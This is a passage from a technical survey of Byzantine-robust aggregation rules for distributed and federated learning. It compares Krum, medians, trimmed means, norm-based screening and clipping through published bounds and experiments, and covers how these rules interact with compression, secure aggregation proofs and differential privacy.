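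In bucketing, proposed by Karimireddy and colleagues, the server randomly shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of s, averages each bucket and passes the averages to a robust rule. This cuts the expected squared distance between honest inputs by a factor of s, but one Byzantine update contaminates its whole bucket, so the Byzantine fraction can grow by the same factor. Karimireddy and colleagues choose the largest s the rule can tolerate, limiting the contaminated fraction to one quarter for Krum and one half for the medians. If a fifth of the workers are Byzantine, buckets can hold two updates for the medians, but bucketing cannot be used with Krum.

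In the mimic example with buckets of two, the coordinate-wise median of the five bucket averages is the correct (0, 1) in 20 of every 21 shuffles. In the other one, every bucket holds two identical updates, and the median is (2, 1) as before. Allouah and colleagues criticise bucketing for this kind of failure. Any given shuffle fails to reduce the disagreement among some sets of updates, and attackers can do the most damage in rounds where this happens. Their own method gives the same guarantee in every round.

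### What the server has to compute

Published bounds on Krum's running time differ mostly in which terms they include. Blanchard and colleagues give O(m²(d + log m)), which covers computing the distances between all pairs of updates and sorting each update's distances. Allouah and colleagues give O(m²d), leaving out the sorting because d is usually much larger than log m. Karimireddy and colleagues give O(m²) because they count only how the work grows with the number of workers.

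For the earlier network of 431,080 parameters and 40 workers, Krum compares 780 pairs of updates, which takes about 336 million squarings per round. Screening takes about 17 million. In general, the ratio is roughly half the number of workers, so it grows as workers are added.

Blanchard and colleagues say that choosing q updates one at a time takes q times as much computation as Krum. The server can avoid this by computing the distances once and redoing only the scores, because removing an update does not change the distances between the others.

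The published limits on Byzantine workers for Krum differ too. The original proof needs m > 2f + 2, Karimireddy and colleagues require fewer than a quarter of the workers to be Byzantine, and Allouah and colleagues need only an honest majority. Allouah and colleagues changed the rule slightly, scoring each update against one more neighbour than the original does. The other differences come from the proofs and what they guarantee.

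The coordinate-wise median takes O(md) operations, and the trimmed mean takes O(md log m) if the server sorts the values in each coordinate. Each pass of Weiszfeld's algorithm for the geometric median also takes O(md). Chen and colleagues cite a faster-converging method, with which their algorithm takes O(md + fd log³(mn)) per round. Nearest-neighbour mixing takes O(m²d), the same as Krum, so adding it to a median removes the median's speed advantage over Krum.

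In the table, the quiet attack uses the seven updates whose correct answer is (1, 0), and the mimic attack uses the ten updates whose correct answer is (0, 1). The limits in the fourth column apply when honest workers agree. Norm-based screening and the trimmed mean use β = α, and Multi-Krum averages the m − f updates with the lowest scores.

| Rule | Quiet attack | Mimic attack | Condition on Byzantine workers | Proven κ at α = 20% | Server cost per round |
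|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.46, 0) | (0.4, 1) | f = 0 | none | O(md) |
| Norm-based screening | (0.2, −0.04) | (0, 1) to (1, 1) | m > 3f | none | O(m(d + log m)) |
| Norm-cap filtering | (0.43, 0) | (0.4, 1) | m > 2f | none | O(m(d + log m)) |
| Krum | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | m > 2f + 2 | 8 | O(m²(d + log m)) |
| Multi-Krum | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | m > 2f + 2 | 8 | O(m²(d + log m)) |
| Geometric median | (0.91, 0.06) | (2, 1) | m > 2f | 7.1 | O(md) per pass |
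| Coordinate-wise median | (0.9, 0) | (2, 1) | m > 2f | 7.1 | O(md) |
| Trimmed mean | (0.93, 0) | (0.67, 1) | m > 2f | 2.7 | O(md log m) |

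## Measured comparisons of the rules

Experiments test how well the rules work over a whole training run, but few published comparisons include norm-based screening. The results also depend heavily on which attacks the researchers chose.

### A spam filter with six Byzantine workers out of 20

Zhou and colleagues compared screening with Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and plain averaging on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails. They trained a logistic regression model on two thirds of the emails and measured its accuracy on the rest. Six of the 20 workers were Byzantine, and the server knew this number. The attackers reversed and doubled their gradients, flipped labels, or used inner product manipulation (IPM) or A Little Is Enough (ALIE) at several strengths.

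When the workers held randomly shuffled emails, the robust rules performed similarly. Without an attack, all of them except Krum matched plain averaging. Plain averaging also worked well under label flipping, IPM with ε = 0.5 and the mildest form of ALIE, so those attacks are weak tests of the defences. It failed under doubled reversed gradients and under IPM with ε = 50. Screening did best in these two cases because it removed the long updates entirely. Krum did better under the mildest ALIE attack than under no attack, probably because the attackers sent updates close to the honest average, which is less noisy than the single update Krum usually returns.

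The rules differed much more when the researchers split the emails by label. Eight workers held only spam and 12 held only legitimate email, with three Byzantine workers in each group. Krum and the coordinate-wise median failed even without an attack, because they look for one typical update and the two groups sent different kinds. The table gives each rule's lowest accuracy over the attacks, excluding IPM with ε = 0.5. In the second column, the workers also trained on emails altered to raise the loss, which prepares a model for test data that differs from its training data.

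| Rule | Ordinary training | Training on altered emails |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-based screening | 76% | 77.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 56% | 61.1% |
| Krum | 46% | 61.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 39% | 42.5% |

About 60% of the emails are legitimate, so a filter that lets everything through classifies about 60% of them correctly. In ordinary training, only screening beat that filter under every attack in the table.

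No robust rule got above 65% accuracy under IPM with ε = 0.5, while plain averaging was unaffected. Zhou and colleagues left this attack out as infeasible, because the honest workers agreed too little for so many attackers. But screening handles short reversed updates like these worst, so the omission helps the rule that ranked first. With the attack included, no robust rule has a worst accuracy more than a few points above that of the filter that lets everything through.

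A second test varied the number of Byzantine workers and did include ε = 0.5, as well as label flipping and ε = 50. On the emails split by label, screening kept at least 80% accuracy with up to four Byzantine workers, and the trimmed mean with up to three. This lead is narrower than 76% against 56%, but the comparison is probably fairer.

On shuffled emails, screening was the first robust rule to break down, at seven Byzantine workers. Krum broke down at eight under IPM with ε = 0.5, although 20 workers with eight Byzantine satisfy its condition m > 2f + 2. With eight Byzantine workers, Krum scores each update on its ten nearest neighbours, and seven of a Byzantine update's ten were identical copies at distance zero. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean did not break down with up to nine Byzantine workers.

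### Accuracy and running time on handwritten digits

Gupta and colleagues trained LeNet on the MNIST digits for 500 rounds. Eight of the 40 workers were faulty and either reversed their gradients without changing the length or relabelled each digit y as 9 − y. In a given round, each worker drew the same images under every rule, so chance differences in the data could not favour one rule.

Most of the rules, including screening, reached similar accuracy. The exception was the geometric median of group averages, with workers grouped in pairs, which failed under reversed gradients and lagged behind the others under relabelling.

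The rules differed clearly in speed:

| Rule | Seconds per round | Seconds for 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-based screening | 0.573 | 286 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.903 | 452 |
| Geometric median of pairs | 1.150 | 575 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 5 updates | 2.225 | 1,112 |
| Geometric median | 2.473 | 1,237 |

These times cover the whole round, including the workers' gradient computations, so the differences between rules are more informative than the ratios. Multi-Krum took about 1.65 seconds longer per round than screening, and the trimmed mean took 0.33 seconds longer. The researchers simulated all 40 workers in Python on one cloud system with 64 virtual processors. A faster implementation of the distance computations could shrink Multi-Krum's gap. On a real network, the time to send 40 updates would be the same under every rule and could outweigh these differences.

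The accuracy result is weaker evidence because the test was not very hard for any of the rules. The plain average still points in the right direction when a fifth of the workers reverse gradients of ordinary length. Gupta and colleagues used the norm-confusing fault only in their tests of averaging over time, not in this comparison.

The rules may also have differed in step size. If the experiment summed the surviving updates, as the paper's algorithm does, while the other rules returned averages, screening took steps about 32 times as long as theirs. Over only 500 rounds, that difference could affect the results more than the choice of rule.

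### Why training survived 40% Byzantine workers

In the digit experiment of Ghosh and colleagues, with 200 workers, the training loss fell as fast under screening as under the trimmed mean, even though workers compressed their updates for screening and sent them in full for the trimmed mean. But the Byzantine workers only added large random noise to their gradients, and screening easily removes such gradients.

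The runs with 40% Byzantine workers converged even though that is above the one-third limit, because the limit is for the worst possible attack and the attacks in these runs were much weaker. In one run, the Byzantine workers changed each digit label y to 9 − y.

Relabelling is much milder with ten classes than with the spam filter's two, where it can reverse the gradient exactly. If a digit classifier gives all ten digits the same probability and there are equally many images of each, swapping digits in pairs produces a last-layer weight gradient almost at right angles to the true one. Averaged over all the ways to pair the digits, its component along the true gradient is −1/9 of the true gradient's length.

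Suppose that 80 of 200 workers swap labels and that the server, in the worst case, discards 80 honest updates, leaving 40 honest and 80 relabelled ones. Their average along the true gradient is (40 − 80/9)/120, or about 0.26, so the model still moves the right way at about a quarter of the normal speed. If the 80 workers reversed their gradients exactly, the average would be (40 − 80)/120, or −0.33. In the spam test, screening broke down at seven Byzantine workers out of 20, where the same calculation gives (6 − 7)/13, just below zero.

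### Screening on a larger network under seven attacks

In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding recent test of screening. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, and smaller networks on digits, on letters and digits together, and on news topics. In each round the server received updates from ten honest workers and four Byzantine ones (28.6% Byzantine). The honest workers held different mixes of classes.

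The setting for H-nobs differs from ordinary training only in that each honest worker multiplies its gradient by its current loss, which gives more influence to workers on which the model performs badly. H-nobs combines this weighting with screening that removes the f longest updates. The weighting makes length less informative, since a high loss alone can make an update long.

The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last ten rounds and up to five runs. The Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks push the malicious update as far from the honest average as possible while keeping its distances to the honest updates within the normal range.

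| What the four Byzantine workers send | Plain average | Screening | Trimmed mean | Coordinate-wise median | Krum | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest average × −1 | 76.5 | 12.2 | 59.7 | 28.0 | 44.7 | 15.5 |
| Honest average × −3 | no result | 57.1 | 44.8 | 23.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Large random noise | 13.8 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 41.7 | 60.2 | 81.9 |
| ALIE | 63.4 | 35.7 | 39.3 | 24.7 | 22.2 | 39.7 |
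| Min-Max | 14.8 | 42.9 | 13.4 | 12.9 | 61.6 | 17.3 |
| Min-Sum | 14.1 | 20.2 | 14.1 | 12.7 | 45.6 | 19.6 |
| An honest update × 5 | 43.5 | 77.0 | 74.4 | 47.9 | 63.6 | 80.2 |

In the first row, accuracy fell to 12.2% with screening, little better than guessing among ten classes, while training with no defence reached 76.5%. The Byzantine fraction was below one third, so the model would still have made progress if all the honest updates had been identical. The server would have kept six honest updates and four reversed ones, and their average would have been (6 − 4)/10, or 0.2, times the honest average.

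But the honest updates differed from one another. The average of several different vectors is usually shorter than the vectors themselves, so the reversed average easily passes the screen. The server then discards the four longest honest updates, which contribute most to the average. If the remaining six contribute, on average, less than two thirds as much as a typical honest update, the four attackers outweigh them and the step reverses.

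The counts of discarded updates also fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, screening discarded 35% of the honest updates from the fifth of workers with the highest losses over all seven attacks, and 91% under the worst one. It removed 63% of the Byzantine updates overall, but none under the attack that hid them best.

Screening worked as designed when the attackers sent noise or an enlarged copy. On the three smaller tasks, its accuracy under these attacks matched its accuracy without attackers to two decimal places, as one would expect if it had removed exactly the four Byzantine updates.

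An attacker can choose whichever attack works best, so Sun, Liu and colleagues also took the lowest accuracy over the seven attacks in each run:

| Task | Guessing | Screening | Trimmed mean | Krum | *FUSE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 12.2% | 13.2% | 21.7% | 73.9% |
| Digits | 10% | 14.8% | 48.2% | 64.0% | 92.4% |
| Letters and digits | 2% | 28.7% | 37.1% | 5.1% | 78.3% |
| News topics | 25% | 26.7% | 30.9% | 64.4% | 77.8% |

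Screening scores lowest of the three standard rules on three of the four tasks. The paper's own rule scores much higher, but its server has 20 correctly labelled examples of each class, which the other rules lack. The server uses these examples to compute a gradient for each class, then tests whether each update looks like a mixture of those gradients with no negative weights. An attack designed to stay within that set of mixtures still lowered the rule's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 65.6%.

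These numbers are noisy. Under Min-Max, screening's accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 32 percentage points across runs, so it makes little sense to rank the rules on gaps of ten points. The averages also leave out runs that collapsed. Screening's figure of 12.2% comes from three of five runs.

Training sometimes failed even without attackers. On letters and digits, plain averaging reached 63.8% with a standard deviation of 34.5 points, which is consistent with four runs near 79% and one near 2%. The loss weighting may therefore cause part of the weakness in the table, and ordinary screening might do better on the same networks.

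### Clipping in recent benchmarks

Other recent comparisons include clipping but not screening. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 200 workers, of which 10% to 40% were malicious. Centred clipping, which limits each update's distance from a running reference, performed much worse as the share of attackers grew. On CIFAR-10 with 40% malicious workers, strongly skewed labels and reversed gradients, both centred clipping and the geometric median diverged. The best existing rule reached 56.2% accuracy, and the new method, which learns a weight for each worker, reached 59.4%.

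The theory behind the new method assumes that no Byzantine update is longer than the longest honest one. Norm-based screening guarantees this whenever β is at least α. Parsa and colleagues instead suggest clipping at a fixed threshold, but this no longer enforces the assumption once the honest gradients have shrunk well below the threshold.

Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, in *Bant*, tested centred clipping on heart recordings from five hospitals, each acting as one worker. The model had to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and the measure was the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is at best 1. Most of their attacks used three or four Byzantine hospitals out of five, where no rule that relies on the updates alone can guarantee anything. The ALIE attack used two:

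| Method | No attack | ALIE, 2 of 5 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping | 0.772 | 0.154 |
| Centred clipping after nearest-neighbour mixing | 0.808 | 0.594 |
| Centred clipping after bucketing | 0.790 | 0.587 |
| *Bant* | 0.830 | 0.770 |

Centred clipping alone failed almost completely, but averaging the updates in small groups first (mixing) recovered much of the lost performance. *Bant* did better, but its server held 100 heart recordings from a public dataset and gave weight only to updates that improved the model on them. With three hospitals flipping labels, well beyond what its guarantees cover, centred clipping with mixing still scored 0.716. Like the 40% runs of Ghosh and colleagues, this mainly shows that random label flips are a weak attack.

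Clipping can also reduce accuracy without an attack. In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025), 20 honest workers trained with several methods, including the one in Malinovskii's thesis that clips the changes in gradients between rounds. That method had the worst validation accuracy throughout training. The paper attributes this to the bias from clipping, which hurts accuracy unless the threshold is chosen with particular care. The experiment used an extra search over 1, 10 and 100 to choose it. In the ARC paper's own tests, an adaptive threshold removed the need for such a search.

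### Model size, tuned attacks and a known number of attackers

Many new comparisons omit norm-based screening. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) tests seven rules on ResNet-20, including Krum, the trimmed mean and two kinds of median. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) covers Krum, both medians and the trimmed mean. Neither includes a rule that ranks updates by norm, so there is little evidence on how screening compares with its newest competitors.

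The networks in the direct comparisons with screening are also small by current standards. The largest is ResNet-18, and Covenant-72B, a language model that volunteers trained over the internet, has about 6,500 times as many parameters. Size matters especially for screening because sampling noise in a large model can let attackers pass the screen with reversed updates many times as long as the gradient. The direct comparisons did not measure how often this happens in large models.

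The attackers also did not adjust their updates to the cutoff. When Sun, Liu and colleagues multiplied the honest average by −1, screening scored 12.2%, and when they multiplied it by −3, screening scored 57.1%. The larger multiple did less damage, presumably because the server recognised more of the updates as too long. An attacker who knew the rule would look in each round for the longest update that still passes, and that length changes as training proceeds. The parity that Gupta and colleagues found and the lead that Zhou and colleagues found both come from attacks of fixed strength.

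Almost every experiment gives the server the number of Byzantine workers. Sun, Liu and colleagues set f to 4 in the attacked runs and to 0 in the runs without attackers, so the latter used plain averaging and did not measure how much screening degrades training when there are no attackers. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* likewise sets the number of values to trim to the true number of Byzantine workers.

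A wrong guess can be expensive. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers, either all honest or with four of them sending random vectors, and varied the server's guess f̂. As the guess rose above the true number, accuracy generally fell in both cases. The paper's theory gives an error floor proportional to

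f̂G² / (m − f − f̂),

where G² measures how much the honest workers' data differ. With m = 16 and f = 4, a correct guess gives 0.5G². Guessing 6 gives G², twice as much, and guessing 7 gives 1.4G². These results are for a general robust training method and not for screening, though extra discards also hurt screening when attackers send short updates.

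## Using norms when updates are compressed or hidden from the server

Norm-based screening needs only one number from each worker, the norm of its update, to decide which updates to keep, whereas Krum and the medians compare the updates themselves. Norms therefore remain useful when the server receives only compressed updates or when encryption hides the updates from it. In both cases, the server must verify that the norms are correct.

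### Screening compressed updates

At 32 bits per number, a network with 11 million parameters produces an update of about 44 megabytes per worker in every round. To save bandwidth, a worker can send an approximation Q(x) of its update x. Ghosh and colleagues allow any δ-approximate compressor, which is a function Q that satisfies

‖Q(x) − x‖² ≤ (1 − δ)‖x‖²

for every x, with δ above 0 and at most 1. At δ = 1 the compressor loses nothing.

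The top-k compressor keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, the vector (3, −1, 0.5, 0.2) becomes (3, 0, 0, 0), which loses about 13% of its squared length. The guaranteed δ is only k/d, here 0.25, because the entries might all be equally large. Ghosh and colleagues used a different compressor in most of their experiments. It sends the sign of each entry and one shared scale, the average absolute value. It needs about one bit per entry, and its δ is about 0.64 if the entries follow a normal distribution.

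Ghosh and colleagues give two ways to screen compressed updates. In Option I, each worker sends its compressed update Q(x) and the norm of the original update x, and the server ranks the reported norms. In Option II, the server computes the norms of the compressed updates itself and ranks those.

Option I is safe only if Byzantine workers cannot lie about the norm. In the seven-update example, suppose both attackers send (−10, 0) and report a length of 0.5. The server keeps both, discards the honest updates (1.2, 0) and (1, 0.2), and returns about (−3.44, −0.04). The plain average is (−2.14, 0), so screening with false norms is worse here than no defence. The analysis of Option I, unlike that of Option II, therefore assumes that attackers can feed any vector into the compressor but cannot tamper with its output. This is realistic when a separate component does the compressing, such as a network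 switch that serves a whole rack of machines.

### Compression and attackers share one error budget

Compression adds to the error that attackers cause. Under Option I, training makes progress only if the error bound's coefficient, (√(1 − δ) + 2α)/(1 − β), is below 1, so the server can tolerate fewer Byzantine workers when the compressor discards more. The table shows the smallest δ that works when β = α, using this coefficient for Option I and the published condition for Option II.

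| Byzantine fraction α | Option I | Option II |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 0.84 | no guarantee |

Part of the gap between the options in how many Byzantine workers they tolerate comes from the proofs. Without compression the two options are the same algorithm, yet the theorem for Option II covers at most about 18% Byzantine workers and the one for Option I about 29%.

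With 10% Byzantine workers, top-k's guaranteed δ meets these conditions only if each worker sends more than half of the entries. The sign compressor, at δ = 0.64, would allow up to about 13% Byzantine workers under Option I.

Compression also raises the error floor by a term of order d²(1 − δ)/n. Ghosh and colleagues point out that this term does not change the order of the floor if δ is at least 1 − α², but with 10% Byzantine workers δ would have to be at least 0.99. In a system of 200 workers with the sign compressor, the compression term would be about 24 times as large as the other two terms together, ignoring constants.

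### Error feedback

Top-k can ignore a small entry forever. If the gradient stays at (1, 0.3) and k = 1, the worker always sends (1, 0), and the second parameter never moves. With error feedback, each worker stores what the compressor dropped and adds it to the next update before compressing again. Leaving out the step size, the worker then sends

(1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1.2), (2, 0).

After five rounds it has sent (5, 1.2) in total, close to the true sum of (5, 1.5), and the missing 0.3 is still in its memory.

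In this example, the messages also vary in length between 1 and 2 even though the true gradient never changes, which affects screening. If the other workers send shorter messages in the fifth round, the server may discard this worker's message. The information in it is then lost, because the worker has already cleared that part of its memory.

Ghosh and colleagues prove convergence with error feedback if they also assume that honest gradients stay below a fixed length σ during training. Their condition tolerates just over 10% Byzantine workers at any compression level, whereas the theorems without error feedback require δ to rise with α. But the error floor gains a term proportional to α²σ²(1 − δ)/δ. This term does not shrink with more data per worker, and its factor (1 − δ)/δ is 99 at δ = 0.01.

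In the regression experiments, error feedback sped up convergence. Workers without compression had to send at least 15 times as many bits as workers with compression before the parameters came within 0.1 of the solution, both when the attackers reversed their gradients and when they added random noise.

In another experiment, workers sent only their 100 largest entries. With 10% Byzantine workers and the same two kinds of attack, screening converged better than the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, probably because this top-k compression sets most entries to zero. With 200 workers and 1,000 parameters, each entry receives a nonzero value from 20 workers on average. A trimmed mean that drops the 20 largest and 20 smallest values can remove every nonzero value and return zero. Screening avoids this because it keeps or discards whole updates.

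### Why adding compression to a robust rule is not enough

The later paper *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2025; published at AISTATS 2026) studies compression with other robust rules and warns that combining the two naively can severely weaken resilience. It uses random-k compression, in which a worker sends k randomly chosen entries of its d-entry gradient and the server multiplies them by d/k. The result equals the gradient on average, but its variance can be as high as (d/k − 1) times the gradient's squared length.

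This noise makes honest workers disagree even if their gradients are identical. If each worker sends a tenth of its entries, the variance is nine times the squared gradient length. An (f, κ)-robust rule can have a squared error as large as κ times this variance, so its guarantee ensures progress only if κ is below 1/9. Even the lowest possible κ, f/(m − 2f), meets this condition only if fewer than about 9% of workers are Byzantine. If workers send a hundredth of their entries, the limit is less than 1%.

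Compression noise also makes a norm screen less strict. When workers send k of the gradient's d entries, honest messages become about √(d/k) times as long as the gradient, or 3.2 times if workers send a tenth of the entries. The screen has to accept messages of that length, so attackers can send longer ones too.

Gupta, Honsell and colleagues have all workers send gradient entries from the same random positions, so that workers with identical gradients still send identical messages after compression. The workers can generate these positions from a shared seed, so they don't need to send them. The server then applies a robust rule to a running average of each worker's messages.

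In image classification experiments, this method withstood attacks better than an earlier one, Byz-DASHA-PAGE, and needed less communication. But its theorem is far from practice because it requires a step size of at most k/(23,200·dL), which is 232,000 times smaller than the usual 1/L when workers send a tenth of their entries. The theorem also requires an (f, κ)-robust rule, so it does not cover norm-based screening.

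*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* combines error feedback with two layers of averaging. The method reaches a gradient norm of ε without large batches. The number of rounds it needs is proportional to 1/ε⁴, or to 1/ε³ with an added technique for reducing sampling noise.

### Screening Newton updates

Another way to save communication is to take fewer, better steps. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which corrects for differences in curvature. For F = ½(100x² + y²), the gradient at (1, 1) is (100, 1), while the Newton update is (1, 1), and subtracting it reaches the minimum in one step.

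*Distributed Newton Can Communicate Less and Resist Byzantine Workers* (Ghosh, Maity and Mazumdar, 2020) introduced COMRADE, which screens workers' updates by their norms. Each worker computes the Hessian and gradient of its own loss and sends the inverse Hessian times the gradient, a vector of d numbers. COMRADE needs one message per worker in each round, whereas earlier distributed Newton methods needed two.

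Screening Newton updates by their norm makes sense because the norm measures how far the worker would move the model. In the bowl example, a screen on gradient norms would accept an attacker's gradient of (0, −100), which pushes y a hundred times harder than the honest gradient does. A screen on Newton updates would limit the attacker's update to a length of about 1.4, while the honest update moves y by 1.

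The theorem for COMRADE nevertheless requires α to be at most of order 1/√(L/λ), which is 10% for a condition number of 100, before constants. The authors conjecture that a more elaborate screening rule could improve this. For a quadratic loss, a better proof seems to be enough. The exact Newton update is then the vector from the minimum to the current parameters, so the error bound of Zhou and colleagues gives

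‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖ ≤ (2α/(1 − β))‖θₜ − θ*‖ + Δ,

where Δ is the largest distance from an honest Newton update to the exact one. With β = α, the distance shrinks to an error floor for any α below one third, whatever the condition number.

A more serious weakness of the published rate is that one of its constants must stay below 1. That constant includes a term of at least 2ν², and ν is close to 1 unless the loss strongly penalizes large parameters, so without such a penalty the theorem guarantees nothing. The meta-reviewer at NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, praised the simplicity of the norm rule but called even the guarantee without attackers rather weak, partly because its error floor rises with the number of workers.

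The experiments trained logistic regression models with 54 to 2,000 parameters on 20 workers. COMRADE withstood up to 20% Byzantine workers that flipped labels or sent −0.9 times their own update. The server discarded two more updates than there were attackers. The −0.9 attack could slow training but not reverse it, because even if all four attackers had passed the screen and the honest updates had been identical, the average would have kept about 46% of its correct length. Inverting a Hessian takes O(d³) operations, which rules out the method in this form for neural networks.

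### When the server sees only the sum

Gradients can reveal private data, and researchers have reconstructed training examples from them. Many federated learning systems therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. In a common version, pairs of workers agree on random masks that cancel out. If one worker holds 5, another holds 7 and their mask is 40, they send 45 and −33. The server adds these to get 12 but cannot recover either original value.

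Hiding individual updates from the server also protects attackers, because the server cannot see which worker sent a huge vector. Krum and median-based rules require comparing encrypted updates with one another, and general methods for computing on hidden data are too slow for this. A norm limit applies to each worker's vector separately, so each worker can prove on its own that it complies.

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) is such a system. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A worker first commits to its update by sending, for each entry, a code that hides the value but prevents the worker from changing it later. It then proves that the squares of the committed entries add up to less than the square of the limit B. The commitments also carry the masks for secure aggregation, so the worker must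 prove the bound for the same vector that enters the sum.

The proof must also show that every entry is small, because cryptographic arithmetic wraps around at some modulus q. For example, if q is 101 and a worker sends (10, 1), the squares add up to 101, which equals 0 modulo 101, so the update appears to have length zero. RoFL prevents this by requiring each entry to be smaller than B, which is already true of any vector shorter than B.

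This attack still matters for recent protocols. *TAPAS* (2026), a protocol that splits the work between two servers, criticises the earlier LZKSA scheme because its norm checks can wrap around and hide inputs of any size. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), published five months later, uses LZKSA to check workers' inputs. It replaces the separate range proofs for each entry with a single response covering all entries, so its safety depends on whether that check can wrap around.

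### What the proofs cost

In RoFL, a worker takes 157 seconds on a fast machine, or 514 seconds on a weak one, to prove that the norm of an update with 262,000 entries is within the limit. It uploads 75 megabytes, 72 times the size of the plain update. The server takes 19 to 20 seconds per worker to check the proof and combine the commitments.

A limit on the largest entry takes much less time to enforce than a limit on the norm. The server can wait until the workers have committed and then ask for proofs about a random sample of entries, which cuts the worker's time from 154 to 9 seconds. Sampling does not work for the norm, because a single oversized entry that the server misses can make the sum of squares wrap around. RoFL instead trains a compressed version of the model with fewer parameters. For an image classifier with 273,000 parameters, this cut the estimated round time from 2,250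 to 208 seconds but lowered accuracy from 85% to 82%.

A Byzantine worker in RoFL can also force the server to abandon the round by using inconsistent masks. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) removes this weakness. Workers encrypt their updates and prove that both the norm and the encryption are correct. The server drops anyone whose proof fails and adds up the other encrypted updates. A committee of 512 workers then helps the server recover the sum of the keys, each only 256 numbers long, which it uses to recover the sum of the updates.

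For an update with about 16,000 entries, each worker computes for about 15 seconds and uploads 660 kilobytes. Each additional worker adds about 15 milliseconds of server time, because the server checks one random combination of all the proofs instead of each proof separately. That is roughly 80 times less server time per entry than in RoFL, although the two teams used different hardware.

In simulations with 1,000 workers, *Armadillo* took 37 to 55 seconds per aggregation. ACORN-robust, an earlier system with similar guarantees, took at least 203 to 341 seconds, mostly because it needs 9 to 13 rounds of messages, compared with three for *Armadillo*, and the server has to wait for slow workers in each round.

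These proofs are practical only for small models, and *Armadillo* leaves large language models out of scope. If the worker's time keeps growing in proportion to the number of entries, a worker would need almost three hours per round for the 11 million parameters of ResNet-18.

### A proven limit is not a ranking

The proofs show only that each norm is below a limit the server announces beforehand. The server cannot use them to identify the longest updates and discard a fixed fraction. To rank the updates, it would need workers to reveal their norms and prove that they are correct. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) partly meets this requirement, since its workers commit to the norm separately from the update, which they scale to a fixed length.

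RoFL adapts the limit to the updates without a ranking. Each worker reports its norm, and the server sets the limit to 1.5 times the median of the reports. A false report does much less harm here than in Option I, because it can only shift the limit, and the worker must still prove that its actual update complies. If 30% of the workers report enormous norms, the median moves only to about the 71st percentile of the honest ones. The server learns the norms, which Lycklama and colleagues consider a minor loss of privacy.

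The result resembles clipping more than screening, since honest workers shorten their updates to fit the limit. If the honest updates all equal g and a fraction α of the workers are Byzantine and send −1.5g, the average is (1 − 2.5α)g. The model therefore moves in the right direction as long as fewer than 40% of the workers are Byzantine. This threshold is between those for screening (one third) and norm-cap filtering (one half).

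Lycklama and colleagues tested this limit against backdoors, with one attacker among the 30 or 40 workers in each round. The limit stopped attempts to make the model misread ordinary images, such as handwritten 7s, without slowing normal training. Backdoors targeting rare images, such as European-style 7s, still succeeded half the time after 75 rounds on the digit task and after 500 rounds on CIFAR-10.

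### Clipping and noise for differential privacy

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but the trained model can still leak data. Differential privacy limits this leak by requiring that changing one data point alters the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance. A smaller ε therefore means stronger privacy. Training methods usually meet this requirement by clipping vectors to a maximum length c and adding random noise in proportion to c.

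If the server clips each worker's update to norm c, this also limits attackers. Changing one clipped update moves the average by at most 2c/m, so the Byzantine workers together can move it by at most 2αc. As with any fixed threshold, this limit is weak once honest gradients are much shorter than c. It does not hold if the workers do the clipping themselves, because a Byzantine worker can skip it.

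Noise that a trusted server adds to the average does not affect the screening. In local differential privacy, however, workers do not trust the server, so each worker adds noise before sending its update, and the noise dominates the norms. For example, suppose a model has a million parameters, and workers clip their gradients to length 1 and add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each entry. The noise alone has length about 1,000, so the ranking of updates by length depends almost entirely on the noise.

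This noise lets attackers pass the norm screen, as sampling noise does, but with vectors 1,000 times as long as in the earlier million-parameter example. With β = α, ten colluding workers among 50 can move the average by about 250 against the gradient, while the 30 honest gradients that survive screening contribute at most 0.75 in total.

The method of Islamov and colleagues clips against a separate reference vector for each worker, but its error floor still contains a term that grows with √(αd) and with the strength of the privacy guarantee, so privacy noise and Byzantine workers increase each other's effect on the error. For an earlier method, limited to strongly convex losses with bounded gradients, they list floor terms of order d/(hε²) and α/ε², where h is the number of honest workers. Adding workers at the same α shrinks only the first term. Secure aggregation can help because each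 worker then needs to add only a small share of the noise.

### Norm rules in real training runs

Covenant-72B, described by Lidin and colleagues, is the clearest large example of a norm rule in open training, with a run of about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant trains on its own for multiple steps before sharing the change in its parameters, because communicating after every step would be too slow. Participants compress these changes more than 146-fold and use error feedback. At 32 bits per number, compression reduces each message from 288 gigabytes to about 2. The norm rule scales contributions relative to the median norm, so like RoFL it limits large updates without discarding a fixed share of updates.

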